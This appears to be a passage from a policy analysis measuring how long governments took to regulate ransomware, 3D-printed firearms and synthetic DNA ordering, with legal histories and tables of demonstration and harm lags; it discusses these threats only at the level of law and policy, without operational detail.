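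The US Treasury addressed ransom payments in an advisory on October 1, 2020. It had already put several ransomware operators, including Bogachev, on its sanctions lists, which makes it illegal for Americans to send them money. The advisory warned that victims, insurers and negotiators could face civil penalties for such a payment even if they did not know who was behind the attack. It created no new offence, so it counts as a first response and not a binding rule. It also left victims unsure whether a payment would be legal, since gangs change their names and rarely identify themselves truthfully. Britain has similar sanctions, but its authorities did not open their first investigation into a suspected breach of the cyber sanctions until 2026, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026).

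### Twenty days after Colonial Pipeline

On May 7, 2021, a gang called DarkSide locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The gang had got in using a stolen password. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers across the south-east queued for petrol for several days. Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The FBI traced the payment through bitcoin's public ledger and recovered most of the coins a month later.

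The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for pipeline security as well as airline passenger screening. On May 27, 20 days after the attack, it ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a security coordinator who could be reached at any time, and check their defences for gaps within 30 days. A second directive in July required specific protections.

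The TSA could act this quickly because a law passed after the September 11 attacks already let it issue binding security directives without first consulting the public. Yet for nearly two decades it had used only voluntary guidelines for pipeline computers, and it issued binding rules only after the ransomware attack. The haste also caused problems. Operators complained that the July requirements were too rigid for pipeline equipment, and the TSA rewrote them a year later.

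### The reporting law still waiting for its rule

For other industries, Congress had to pass a law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which was enacted on March 15, 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns after Colonial Pipeline and SolarWinds, an espionage campaign discovered in 2020. The act requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but these duties do not apply until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule that sets out who must report and what.

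| Step | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a proposed rule | March 15, 2024, by law | 20 days late, on April 4, 2024 |
| Publish the final rule | October 4, 2025, by law | Missed |
| Publish the final rule | May 2026, CISA's own new target | Missed |
| Publish the final rule | September 2026, CISA's next target | Missed; sent to the White House for review on October 1 |

*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the review was still pending on November 10, 2026. By then the final rule was 13 months past its legal deadline. CISA had just released a more detailed incident form, but it is voluntary for private companies outside special regimes such as the one for pipelines.

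Some of the delay came from a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, but more of it probably came from the size of the task. CISA had estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, less paperwork, and a rule that matched the reporting duties that banks, hospitals and others already have. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into that last problem, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The complaint is fair, since a hospital in the middle of an attack should not have to write four versions of the same report. But Congress gave CISA three and a half years to resolve it, and in the meantime the government has had to estimate how much ransomware there is.

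### Australia counts the payments

Australia started later but had its rules in force sooner. Its Cyber Security Act received royal assent on November 29, 2024, and the duty to report ransom payments began on May 30, 2025. Any business with an annual turnover of at least A$3 million, and any operator of designated critical infrastructure, must report within 72 hours of paying. The duty covers payments that someone else makes on the victim's behalf, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Cyber Security (Ransomware Payment Reporting) Rules 2025* (2025). It also covers payment in gifts or services, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Factsheet ransomware payment reporting*. The department focused on educating companies until the end of 2025 and then moved towards enforcement. The maximum fine is A$19,800, which is small compared with many ransoms.

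The government learned of 94 payments in the first eight months, 19 of them by critical infrastructure operators, according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups*. That is about 141 a year. Australia's cyber agency responded to 138 ransomware incidents in the year to June 2025, according to TechNadu's *Australian Cyber Threat Report*. Unless almost every victim pays, the agency was missing a large share of attacks.

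According to a survey quoted in *Ransomware is booming* (2026), 95% of Australian victims paid. That figure is hard to believe, and the survey comes from a company that sells data recovery. Coveware, a firm that negotiates for victims, found that only about a quarter of its clients were paying in late 2025. The gap between the two figures is a good argument for compulsory reporting.

### Whether to ban payment

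On December 3, 2026, the British government announced that it would ban ransom payments by the public sector and by critical infrastructure operators. Medium and large organizations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and file a second report after 28 days. The measures are to go into a National Security Bill and are not yet law. The government had consulted on the ban in early 2025 and committed to it that July.

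The plan has also been scaled back. In 2025 the government promised a system in which victims outside the banned sectors would tell officials before paying, so that officials could block an illegal payment. Martin found no mention of that system in the new announcement. Victims will now disclose a payment only after making it. The smallest businesses will not have to report at all.

One argument for banning ransom payments is that each payment funds the next attack. A hospital that pays may be doing the best thing for its patients, but it makes other hospitals more attractive targets, and no single victim can solve that problem by refusing to pay. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, also warns that victims who pay may not recover their data and that criminals may attack them again.

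The case against banning ransom payments is strongest for the organisations the British ban would cover. If a hospital has no usable backups, a ban could mean weeks of cancelled operations for patients who had no say in its computer security. A company under a ban may also pay secretly, which gives it good reason to hide the attack from the police. It is also unclear whether criminals would notice the ban, since many attacks are opportunistic and Britain does not intend to publish a full list of the infrastructure operators covered. When Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, the government did not reply.

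The Cabinet Office calls the ban the first of its kind, which is true only at the national level. North Carolina barred its state and local public bodies from paying in 2021, and Florida did so in 2022. In 2024 a gang attacked Florida's health department anyway, did not get paid and published a large quantity of patient data. One case isn't enough to tell whether the bans reduce attacks over time, but it shows that patients can have their data published when a public body doesn't pay. It would be sensible to fund backups and recovery before banning payments. The British plan includes £90 million, but that is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which could still legally pay.

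In their international pledges on ransomware, governments have made promises only about their own conduct. The White House convened the Counter Ransomware Initiative in October 2021 with about 30 countries, and it has since grown to around 70 members. In 2023, some 40 countries pledged that their central governments would not pay ransoms. At a summit in Singapore in October 2025, members issued guidance on protecting supply chains. These measures are not legally binding, though the initiative also helps police and cyber agencies share information.

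### What has happened to the money

Nobody has a complete count of ransomware attacks. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, adds up payments to digital wallets that it has linked to gangs. The FBI counts complaints from victims, but many victims never file one.

| Year | Payments traced by Chainalysis | Ransomware complaints to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.9 billion | 2,474 |
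| 2021 | $1.0 billion | 3,729 |
| 2022 | $0.6 billion | 2,385 |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 2,825 |
| 2024 | $0.9 billion | 3,156 |

Chainalysis estimated ransom payments of about $820 million in 2025, while the number of victims named on the gangs' leak sites rose by about half. Gangs seem to be attacking more organizations and earning less from them, but they also exaggerate, and a name on a leak site does not prove that an attack succeeded. There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet.

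The timing of the laws doesn't match the changes in ransom payments. Payments fell by about two-fifths in 2022, but CIRCIA, which passed that year, did not yet impose any requirements. Russia had just invaded Ukraine, and the war split at least one large gang. Payments then doubled in 2023 under the same laws. In early 2024 police seized the systems of LockBit, the most active group at the time, and another leading gang vanished after collecting $22 million from a health-payments company. Better backups probably helped reduce payments throughout. Australia's reporting requirement began only in mid-2025, and such requirements do not forbid payment.

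Totals for recent years also tend to be too low at first, because investigators keep finding wallets that received ransoms. Chainalysis first estimated 2024 payments at $814 million and later raised the figure to about $890 million, which reduced the estimated year-on-year decline from 35% to 29%. Compulsory reporting, by contrast, will push official counts up. Australia's Home Affairs department expects the number of reported payments to rise as companies get used to the requirement, so an early increase may reflect better reporting rather than more crime.

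### The lags from three start dates

The table gives the lags in years, using September 2013 as the harm date because CryptoLocker was the first use of the 1996 method to do serious, large-scale damage.

| Binding rule | Demonstration lag from December 1989 | Demonstration lag from May 1996 | Harm lag from September 2013 | Implementation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking law amendment, September 2008 | 18.8 | 12.4 | −4.9 | under 0.1 |
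| California ransomware crime, September 2016 | 26.8 | 20.4 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| US pipeline directive, May 2021 | 31.5 | 25.1 | 7.7 | under 0.1 |
| CIRCIA, March 2022 | 32.3 | 25.9 | 8.5 | 4.7 so far |
| Australian payment reporting, November 2024 | 35.0 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| UK payment ban, not yet law | 37.0 so far | 30.6 so far | 13.2 so far | not started |

Counting from 1989 gives the longest response times but is the hardest choice to defend. The AIDS Trojan did extort people that year, so read literally, 1989 is also the harm date, but the Trojan's encryption failed and modern ransomware works differently. The right demonstration date is May 1996, when someone first showed an attack that victims could not undo. Measuring government slowness from 1996 is still unfair, because there was little ransomware to regulate for most of the next 17 years.

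September 2013 is the most defensible start for judging governments. The parts missing from earlier ransomware were in place by then, the damage was clear, and American officials issued a public warning within two months. A 2006 start could also be argued for, because GPCode was already using public-key encryption on real victims, and it would add about seven years to each harm lag. Even counting from 2013, the United States took eight and a half years to pass a general reporting law. More than four years after that, most of the companies it was written for still have no duty to report under it.

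## 3D-printed firearms

A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design file by stacking thin layers of material, usually plastic. With the right file, a home printer costing a few hundred dollars can make some or all of a gun's parts. The maker doesn't go through a background check, and the gun has no serial number, so police can't trace it to a buyer.

The US government acted against the first fully printed handgun within two days, much faster than it acted on drones or ransomware. It relied on arms-export rules, and the restriction was in dispute for most of the next eight years. Congress had already banned undetectable plastic guns in 1988, long before anyone could print one. Neither measure did much about most of the guns Americans have printed since, which contain metal parts and worry police because they are untraceable.

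### The Liberator

On May 4, 2013, a Texas group called Defense Distributed fired a plastic pistol named the Liberator. The group's founder, Cody Wilson, a 25-year-old self-described anarchist, said that "the technology will break gun control". The group released the design files on May 6, according to a Forbes report quoted by The Truth About Guns, a gun-rights blog.

The demonstration date is May 2013 because the Liberator worked and anyone could download its design. The gun held a single round and broke after a few shots, according to *Printing Violence* (2025), a report by the American gun-control group Everytown. Starting instead from 2012, when a hobbyist fired a gun with one printed part, would add less than a year to the lags.

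The State Department's letter to Wilson, dated May 8, cited the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which require a licence to export weapons or technical data about them. According to the text TCT Magazine published, showing such data to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. People abroad can open a public web page, so on this reading Wilson had exported a weapon design by uploading it.

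The letter said only that Defense Distributed "may have" released controlled data, and asked the group to submit ten sets of files for an official ruling. Burns (2013), an export lawyer, took this as a sign that the department wasn't sure the rules applied. The Digital Media Law Project noted that the letter was phrased as a request, but that ignoring it would likely bring sanctions. The letter therefore counts as a first response, not a binding rule.

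Wilson removed the files on the Thursday. By then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times, according to International Business Times' *Defcad Removal*, and copies remained on file-sharing sites. Burns wrote that the department could not undo the files' release.

### How the export order came undone

Defense Distributed submitted its files and was still waiting for a ruling almost two years later. In May 2015, it and a gun-rights group sued the State Department, arguing that the government could not require a licence to publish information. The courts initially sided with the government. A federal judge in Texas refused to suspend the controls, an appeals court upheld that decision in 2016, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2018.

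The government then settled the case, although it had been winning. In the settlement, made public in July 2018, the State Department agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its files and to pay almost $40,000 towards its legal costs. The Trump administration was already planning to move most ordinary firearms from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's, which has looser rules.

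Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the release. On July 31, 2018, the day before Defense Distributed planned to relaunch its online library, a federal judge in Seattle ordered the State Department not to carry out the change. The group had put some files back online a few days earlier. In November 2019 the judge struck down the State Department's decision because the department had not given Congress the required notice or properly explained why files it had long called dangerous no longer were.

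The transfer to the Commerce Department followed a similar path. Commerce published its rule in January 2020 and, after pressure from Congress, kept control over printer-ready gun files posted on the open internet. The states still thought the rule was too weak, and in March the Seattle judge blocked the transfer of gun files. An appeals court lifted the block in April 2021, and Commerce took over the files the next month. According to Everytown, posting such a file where foreigners can access it is now generally a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

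After eight years, the legal position was close to what the State Department had asserted in the first week. Meanwhile, designs had spread and improved. Everytown cites research by Stefan Schaufelbühl and colleagues, who by April 2023 had found more than 1,000 gun designs in about 2,100 places online. An export rule also does not stop one American from giving a file to another, which limits its use against domestic crime. Some websites simply ask members to confirm that they live in the United States.

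### Whether a gun file is speech

The lawsuit centered on the unusual dual role of design files, which a person can read to learn how an object works and a machine can follow to make it. Publishing instructions is normally protected speech in the United States, and courts are especially hostile to requiring government permission before publication, but selling a weapon abroad has no such protection.

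Courts had faced a similar problem with software. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but allowed the restriction because it was aimed at what the program did.

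A printer-ready gun file looks more like the DVD program. Someone can use it without understanding or even reading it, and the government objects to the gun, not any idea in the file. This argument is much weaker for an engineering drawing, a news report or a political essay about printed guns. The Commerce Department's rule roughly follows this distinction, since it covers files that are ready for a machine.

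The judges in the Defense Distributed case never decided whether the files were speech. In 2016 the appeals court left the controls in place because it thought a mistaken release would do permanent harm, and the Seattle judge ruled on procedure. Farrar notes in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that the Supreme Court did not address the question either when it ruled on home-built guns in 2025.

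### The 1988 ban on plastic guns

Congress passed the Undetectable Firearms Act in November 1988, more than 24 years before the Liberator. Manufacturers had begun making pistols with plastic frames, and people feared that hijackers would carry them through airport metal detectors. The best known of these pistols, the Glock, contained more than a pound of metal, and nobody was selling a gun that the act would have banned.

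*The Undetectable Firearms Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) explains the act's two tests. A gun must be at least as easy to detect as 3.7 ounces of stainless steel, and a handgun's main parts must show their true shape on an X-ray machine. The act bans making, owning or selling a gun that fails either test, so it applied from the start to anyone who 3D-printed one.

The Undetectable Firearms Act has always had an expiry date. Congress renewed it in 1998 and 2003, and it was due to expire again on December 9, 2013, seven months after the Liberator appeared. The pistol's designers had complied with the law by including a piece of metal that served no other purpose (domain-b, *US government orders removal of 3D printer-made gun blueprints from the web*, 2013). Anyone who printed the gun could leave that piece out. Senator Chuck Schumer wanted to require metal in a part the gun needed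 to fire. The National Rifle Association (NRA) opposed any expansion, Senate Republicans blocked the change, and on December 9 Congress renewed the law unchanged for ten years.

The next renewal was also difficult. The Senate passed a permanent version of the act in 2023 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it, according to *Reed, Grassley Lead Effort to Renew the Undetectable Firearms Act*, from Senator Reed's office. Congress extended the act for short periods and then, in March 2024, renewed it until March 8, 2031.

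Opponents and supporters agree that the law came early. Representative Ogles's office (2024) objected that it had banned "previously nonexistent firearms" and called it archaic. The federal prosecutors' association NAAUSA (2024) credited it with deterring manufacturers from making undetectable guns. That is plausible, because a licensed manufacturer with a factory has a lot to lose, but it is hard to prove that the law is why companies didn't make them.

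The deterrent is much weaker for someone printing a gun at home. In November 2021, police and federal agents in Wisconsin seized a printed pistol that did not set off a certified metal detector. According to *Privately Made Firearms*, a report by ATF, the federal agency that regulates guns, this was the first documented seizure of a working, undetectable printed gun. Prosecutors charged the owner, a convicted felon, with illegal possession and with having an unregistered weapon, but not under the 1988 act, even though it bans guns like his.

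Congress passed the Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 to keep plastic guns from getting through security checkpoints, but it did not foresee that people would make guns at home in large numbers, or that most of those guns would contain enough metal to be legal under the act. The act does not address detectable guns that have no serial number.

### Kits and the 2022 federal rule

Untraceable guns, often called ghost guns, became common through kits sold online, which contained nearly finished frames and the parts to complete them. Under the federal government's earlier reading of the law, an unfinished frame was not a firearm, so a buyer needed no background check.

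States acted first. California passed a law in July 2016 requiring people who made their own guns to get serial numbers for them, starting in July 2018. New Jersey went further in November 2018, making it illegal to print guns without a licence or to distribute the files for printing them to people without a manufacturing licence. By June 2026, 11 states generally prohibited printed guns and six more required serial numbers on them, according to Everytown figures reported by the Associated Press (Lieb, 2026, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*).

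In April 2022, the federal government changed its interpretation of gun law with a rule on "frames and receivers", the parts that hold a gun's working mechanism and that US law regulates as the gun itself. From that August, sellers had to treat many gun kits as firearms, which meant adding serial numbers and running background checks on buyers. Licensed dealers also had to put a serial number on any home-made gun they took into stock.

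Kit sellers and gun owners sued, and lower courts ruled for them. On March 26, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The majority held that the word "weapon" in a 1968 law could cover an unfinished object whose purpose was clear. Because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, the court needed to find only that the law applied to some kits, and it did not decide harder cases.

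The rule works because kits have a seller, but someone who prints a frame at home for personal use doesn't buy one, so no dealer runs a check. Everytown argues that restrictions on kits have pushed people towards printing, which is probably right. Even so, the total number of ghost guns seems to have fallen where the rules are strictest. California police recovered 17% fewer ghost guns in crimes in 2025 than the year before and 37% fewer than in 2021, according to the governor's figures in Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). If those figures include printed guns, as the term "ghost guns" normally does, printed guns have not fully replaced guns made from kits.

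### Printers that refuse to print

The newest laws target the printers themselves. In March 2025 the Manhattan district attorney asked Creality, a large Chinese printer maker, to add software that would detect gun parts and block their printing. His letters to the industry had no effect, according to All3DP, a 3D-printing magazine. New York's governor signed the first law to require such software on May 27, 2026, as part of the state budget.

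A panel of experts will set New York's standards. 3D printers would have to compare each design with a library of gun parts and block close matches. The requirement won't start before 2029, and the panel can postpone it if the technology isn't ready. The same law makes it a felony to manufacture major gun parts without a licence, or to distribute gun-printing files without the right licences.

California followed on September 26, 2026, with a law that its legislature had weakened on the way. The changes are visible in the successive versions summarized in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026):

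| | Version of June 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The state justice department, by September 2028 | The department, within two years of an industry standard from ASTM International |
| Start of the sales ban | December 1, 2029 | No fixed date |
| If nobody writes a standard | Not applicable | The department can stop checking for one after July 1, 2029 |

California has passed a ban that may never take effect, because it depends on a technical standard from ASTM International, a private organization that the state cannot order to write one. The ban exempts printers that people already own (Udinmwen, 2026, *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*).

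Supporters of the laws point out that makers of colour printers and copiers long ago agreed to block the copying of banknotes. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a country has just a handful of banknote designs and central banks can add hidden marks for machines to find. Gun designers, by contrast, have a strong incentive to change a part until the software no longer recognizes it.

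Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports both states' legislation but that "it's not going to work". He said criminals would alter the designs or print elsewhere. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that the checks would flag ordinary objects such as pipes and wall hooks, which can resemble gun parts. Checking designs over the internet would also expose people's private work. A company that sells shape-matching software says the method is mature, but it has a financial interest in saying so.

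Blocking software could be useful even if it didn't stop determined gunmakers. Police have found several teenagers who printed guns with ordinary home machines, including a 14-year-old in Detroit. Printers that blocked gun designs might stop some teenagers like these. But there are already more than 3 million 3D printers in the world, so even a flawless blocking requirement for new ones would take years to have much effect.

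### Countries that already had a law

In Britain and Japan, police could act against printed guns as soon as the first one appeared. Both countries ban private handguns almost completely and require official permission to make any gun. These laws apply regardless of what the gun is made of or which machine made it.

Japan brought its first case within a year. In May 2014 police arrested Yoshitomo Imura, a 27-year-old college employee in Kawasaki, after finding five plastic guns at his home, at least two of which could fire lethal rounds. That October a court in Yokohama sentenced him to two years in prison under existing laws against making and possessing weapons, so parliament did not need to pass a new law.

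After the Liberator's release, Britain's Home Office updated its guidance to confirm that the Firearms Act 1968 covered printed guns and their parts. In 2019 a London court sentenced a student, Tendai Muswere, to three years in prison for making a printed gun. Police in both countries could charge a person who had made a working gun without anyone first having to decide whether a half-finished frame counted as one.

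General gun laws covered design files less completely than the guns themselves, and Japan and Britain took more than a decade to address the files. Japan made it a crime in June 2024 to encourage illegal gun possession online, including by posting instructions for making guns, after a man killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a home-made gun that was not printed. A British bill introduced in February 2025 proposed an offence of possessing gun-printing templates for use in serious crime.

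A law that already applies may also fail to prevent an attack. The first well-known deadly attack involving printed gun parts happened in Germany, which has strict gun licensing. On October 9, 2019, Stephan Balliet failed to break into a synagogue in Halle and then shot two people dead nearby. His home-made weapons included some printed parts. He wrote beforehand that his methods would interest people in countries with strict gun laws.

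### How many printed guns there are

The figures most often quoted for printed guns mostly cover other guns. According to ATF, American police recovered and traced 92,702 suspected privately made firearms between 2017 and 2023, a category that includes kit guns, printed guns and small devices that turn a pistol into a machine gun.

| Year | Privately made firearms traced |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 |
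| 2018 | 2,648 |
| 2019 | 5,926 |
| 2020 | 8,504 |
| 2021 | 19,273 |
| 2022 | 27,232 |
| 2023 | 27,490 |

ATF links these guns to about 1,700 homicide cases, but it doesn't know how many of the guns were printed. It says the early ones were typically built from kits and that police have encountered printed ones increasingly often. Some of the growth came from officers learning to recognize and report such guns. ATF did not improve its tracing system to better identify printed guns until August 2024.

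Schaufelbühl and colleagues, cited by Everytown, provide the best separate count. They searched news and police reports and found 186 police encounters with printed guns worldwide between mid-2014 and August 2023, including 110 in North America. That is far smaller than ATF's total, but a search of public reports will miss many cases, and one encounter can involve many weapons. In 2024, for example, police in New York State seized more than 100 printed guns from one man.

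Wilson has used the low numbers to argue that the threat is exaggerated. "Ghost guns are yet to pose a meaningful or tangible threat," he told AmmoLand, a gun-rights site, whose *DOJ Report Rebukes Some Government Claims on Gun Trafficking* (2024) reported that only 3% of trafficked guns came from kits or printers. This appears to come from an ATF finding that 316 of 9,708 trafficking investigations, or 3.3%, involved privately made guns. The ATF figure covers investigations opened from 2017 to 2021, before the two highest years in the table. It also largely leaves out people who print a gun for their own use, since they are not traffickers.

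The sceptics are still right that printed guns account for a small share of gun homicides in the United States. More than 100,000 Americans died in gun homicides in the seven years that ATF studied, nearly all of them shot with factory-made guns. The reasons to worry about printed guns are the trend and who uses them. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found 13 times as many incidents in 2020 to 2022 as in the three years before. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan, and police say the gun was probably printed. Printed guns also matter more in countries where criminals cannot easily buy or steal factory-made ones.

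### The lags

The table gives the lags in years from May 2013 and uses the Halle attack of October 2019 as the harm date. That choice is debatable because only some parts of Balliet's guns were printed. A stricter definition of a 3D-printed gun would move the harm date later and shorten every positive harm lag.

| Binding rule | Demonstration lag | Harm lag | Implementation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
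| US Undetectable Firearms Act, November 1988 | −24.5 | −30.9 | 0.1 |
| California serial numbers, July 2016 | 3.2 | −3.2 | 1.9 |
| New Jersey ban on printing and files, November 2018 | 5.5 | −0.9 | under 0.1 |
| US Commerce Department file controls, January 2020 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| US frame-or-receiver rule, April 2022 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| New York printer blocking, May 2026 | 13.1 | 6.6 | at least 2.6 |
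| California printer blocking, September 2026 | 13.4 | 7.0 | no fixed date |
| Japan, existing ban on unlicensed guns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan, online gun instructions, June 2024 | 11.1 | 4.7 | 0.1 |

The zeros for Japan are a convention. Its main gun law dates from 1958, but a lag of minus 55 years would wrongly imply that lawmakers had anticipated 3D-printed guns. The American figure of minus 24.5 years does reflect early action, since Congress had plastic guns in mind. Yet Japan's law allowed police to arrest someone for making an ordinary printed gun at home, while the American act allowed this only if the gun was undetectable.

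## Synthetic DNA ordering

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer submits a sequence, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's chemical units, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Some orders are for short strands called oligonucleotides, and others for whole genes. Laboratories use this DNA to develop vaccines, test drugs and study how cells work. A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesizer and make DNA itself instead of ordering it.

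Someone could order the genetic material of a deadly virus and use it to make the virus. No known attack has used ordered DNA, so officials have had only demonstrations and warnings to act on. In December 2006 a US advisory board recommended requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that check their orders. That requirement is due to take full effect in October 2027.

### What suppliers check

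Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and an expert usually reviews any match. The company also checks the buyer's identity, whether the institution exists and whether the name appears on a sanctions list. Vaccine researchers also need DNA from dangerous pathogens, so after a match the company asks what the buyer plans to do with it. It can then ship the order, refuse it or report it to the FBI.

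*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as a chokepoint, a step that most attackers must pass through and a few identifiable firms control. Synthesis turns a sequence on a computer into physical material. Printed guns have no equivalent chokepoint, because the person who downloads the file usually owns the printer.

US law already covered much of what an attacker would do after the DNA arrived. The government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that nobody may hold without permission, and the list also includes the genomes of some of its viruses. A company that sold one of those genomes to an unauthorized buyer could be breaking the law. But no federal law required companies to check what they were making, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) explain in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening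 policies*.

### Poliovirus from a published sequence

In July 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer, of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, reported that they had made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The virus paralysed or killed the mice they injected. Wimmer told the *New York Times* that the work was a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

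The biology did not surprise virologists. In 1981 David Baltimore and his student Vincent Racaniello worked out poliovirus's genetic sequence. Six months later they showed that mammalian cells produced the virus when given a DNA copy of its genome. After that, experts expected that anyone who could build the genome could in principle produce the virus.

Baltimore and Racaniello copied their DNA from real poliovirus in 1981, whereas the Stony Brook team started in 2002 from sequence data and DNA that anyone could buy. An attacker following the Stony Brook team would not have to steal a sample or find one in nature, so 2002 is the right demonstration date. Counting from 1981 would add 21 years to every lag, and in the early part of that period there was hardly a mail-order DNA business to regulate.

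### A law against making smallpox

George Church, a Harvard geneticist, circulated one of the first proposals for controls in June 2004. He wanted suppliers to check every order against the select agents and the government to license synthesis machines and their chemicals. A central clearinghouse would look for related orders placed with different companies and report suspicious ones to the police. The policy that the White House issued 22 years later includes versions of the first two ideas.

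Congress passed a much narrower law, which on December 17, 2004 made it a crime to acquire, engineer or synthesize the smallpox virus without authorization, punishable by 25 years to life in prison and a fine of up to $2 million. Building smallpox from synthetic DNA was extremely difficult at the time, but Congress anticipated that it might become easier. It had legislated ahead of a threat in much the same way with plastic guns in 1988.

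The industry objected to the law's definition of smallpox, which included any virus with more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence. That arguably covered vaccinia, the related virus used in smallpox vaccine, so a company that filled a routine order for a vaccine laboratory might have helped commit a felony with a 25-year minimum sentence. The law also didn't specify how companies should check orders to avoid this risk. The advisory board recommended repeal in 2006, but Congress left the law in place.

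### Suppliers write their own rules

In June 2006 the *Guardian* published an article titled "Did anyone order smallpox?" Its reporter had used an invented company name and the address of a London house to buy 78 letters of the smallpox genome, which is about 185,000 letters long. The fragment was harmless, and scientists had advised on the choice. But many suppliers screened orders only sometimes or not at all, which embarrassed the industry.

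Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on common practices. One of them, Blue Heron Biotech, had been trying out screening software since the anthrax letters of 2001. The consortium agreed with the FBI on how members should report suspicious orders, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

The companies had good commercial reasons to move before the government did. They had seen what Congress passed in 2004 and wanted to influence any further regulation. They also knew that one disaster traced to mail-order DNA could ruin the market for all of them. They could start with imperfect software and improve it, whereas a regulator would have to define a dangerous sequence precisely enough to punish someone for selling it.

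The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel advising the US government, discussed that problem in a report it approved in December 2006. The board found that scientists did not agree on how to identify the sequences that mattered or how best to screen for them. It nevertheless recommended common, mandatory screening standards and tying federal research money to the use of suppliers that met them. The gene-splicing guidelines of the 1970s had also relied on grants as leverage.

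Government departments began working on a response in June 2007 and chose voluntary guidelines, which officials could update as the science changed and run without a new regulatory apparatus. An outside report that October set out stronger options, such as requiring companies to use approved screening software. In 2026, Epstein, a co-author of that report, and his colleagues noted that the government had still not adopted these options.

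A group of German companies drafted an industry code under which human experts would review worrying matches. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper alternative that would automatically check orders against a fixed list. Critics said it was weaker than the screening many firms already did, and the two companies dropped it by September.

Three sets of rules then appeared within 24 days. The German group finished its code on November 3, 2009. On November 19 five companies, including GeneArt and DNA2.0, announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and its Harmonized Screening Protocol. Members promised to screen every order and customer, have an expert review possible pathogen genes, refuse and report suspicious orders, and keep records for eight years. On November 27 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft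 of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*. Its stated aim was to reduce the risk that "individuals with ill intent" would exploit the industry.

### Thirteen years of voluntary guidance

HHS issued the final guidance in October 2010. Like the industry protocol, it was soft law, meaning it set expectations without legal penalties. It did not bind even scientists with federal grants, so the board's funding recommendation remained unused.

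Many experts thought guidance was the right choice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, welcomed it because it cost little, could start at once and would be easy for other countries to copy. She argued against anything stricter. A National Academies study that year had found that nobody could yet reliably predict from a sequence alone whether it would cause disease. Some people in the industry complained that the guidance set a lower standard than they already met.

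The scientific difficulty was a fair reason for caution in 2007 but a weaker one after 2010, when HHS guidance got around it by pointing suppliers to pathogens and toxins that the law already controlled. A funding condition could have used the same lists. In 2015, almost nine years after the recommendation, a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that most suppliers were following the guidance. It added that a funding condition would give companies a strong incentive to comply, since federally funded scientists made up much of the US market.

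In January 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues published their synthesis of horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox. Scientists had considered viruses of this family too large and complicated to build from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not on the regulated lists, but its synthesis made the fear behind the 2004 smallpox law much harder to dismiss.

HHS held meetings in 2018 about revising its 2010 guidance, but the effort then lapsed. It requested comments in August 2020, published a draft in April 2022 and issued new guidance in October 2023. The 2010 version had addressed only companies selling double-stranded DNA. The new version was still voluntary, but it added RNA and short strands. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, shows that it also addressed customers, resellers and the makers of benchtop machines.

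States did little to regulate synthetic DNA orders. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required suppliers to obtain certification or face fines of up to $1,000 a day. A local technology council opposed it, arguing that the matter needed federal regulation, and its sponsors withdrew it. In August 2022, 20 years after the poliovirus paper, California passed a law that applied only to its state university system, directing it to write purchasing rules that favour suppliers with safeguards.

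### What voluntary screening achieved

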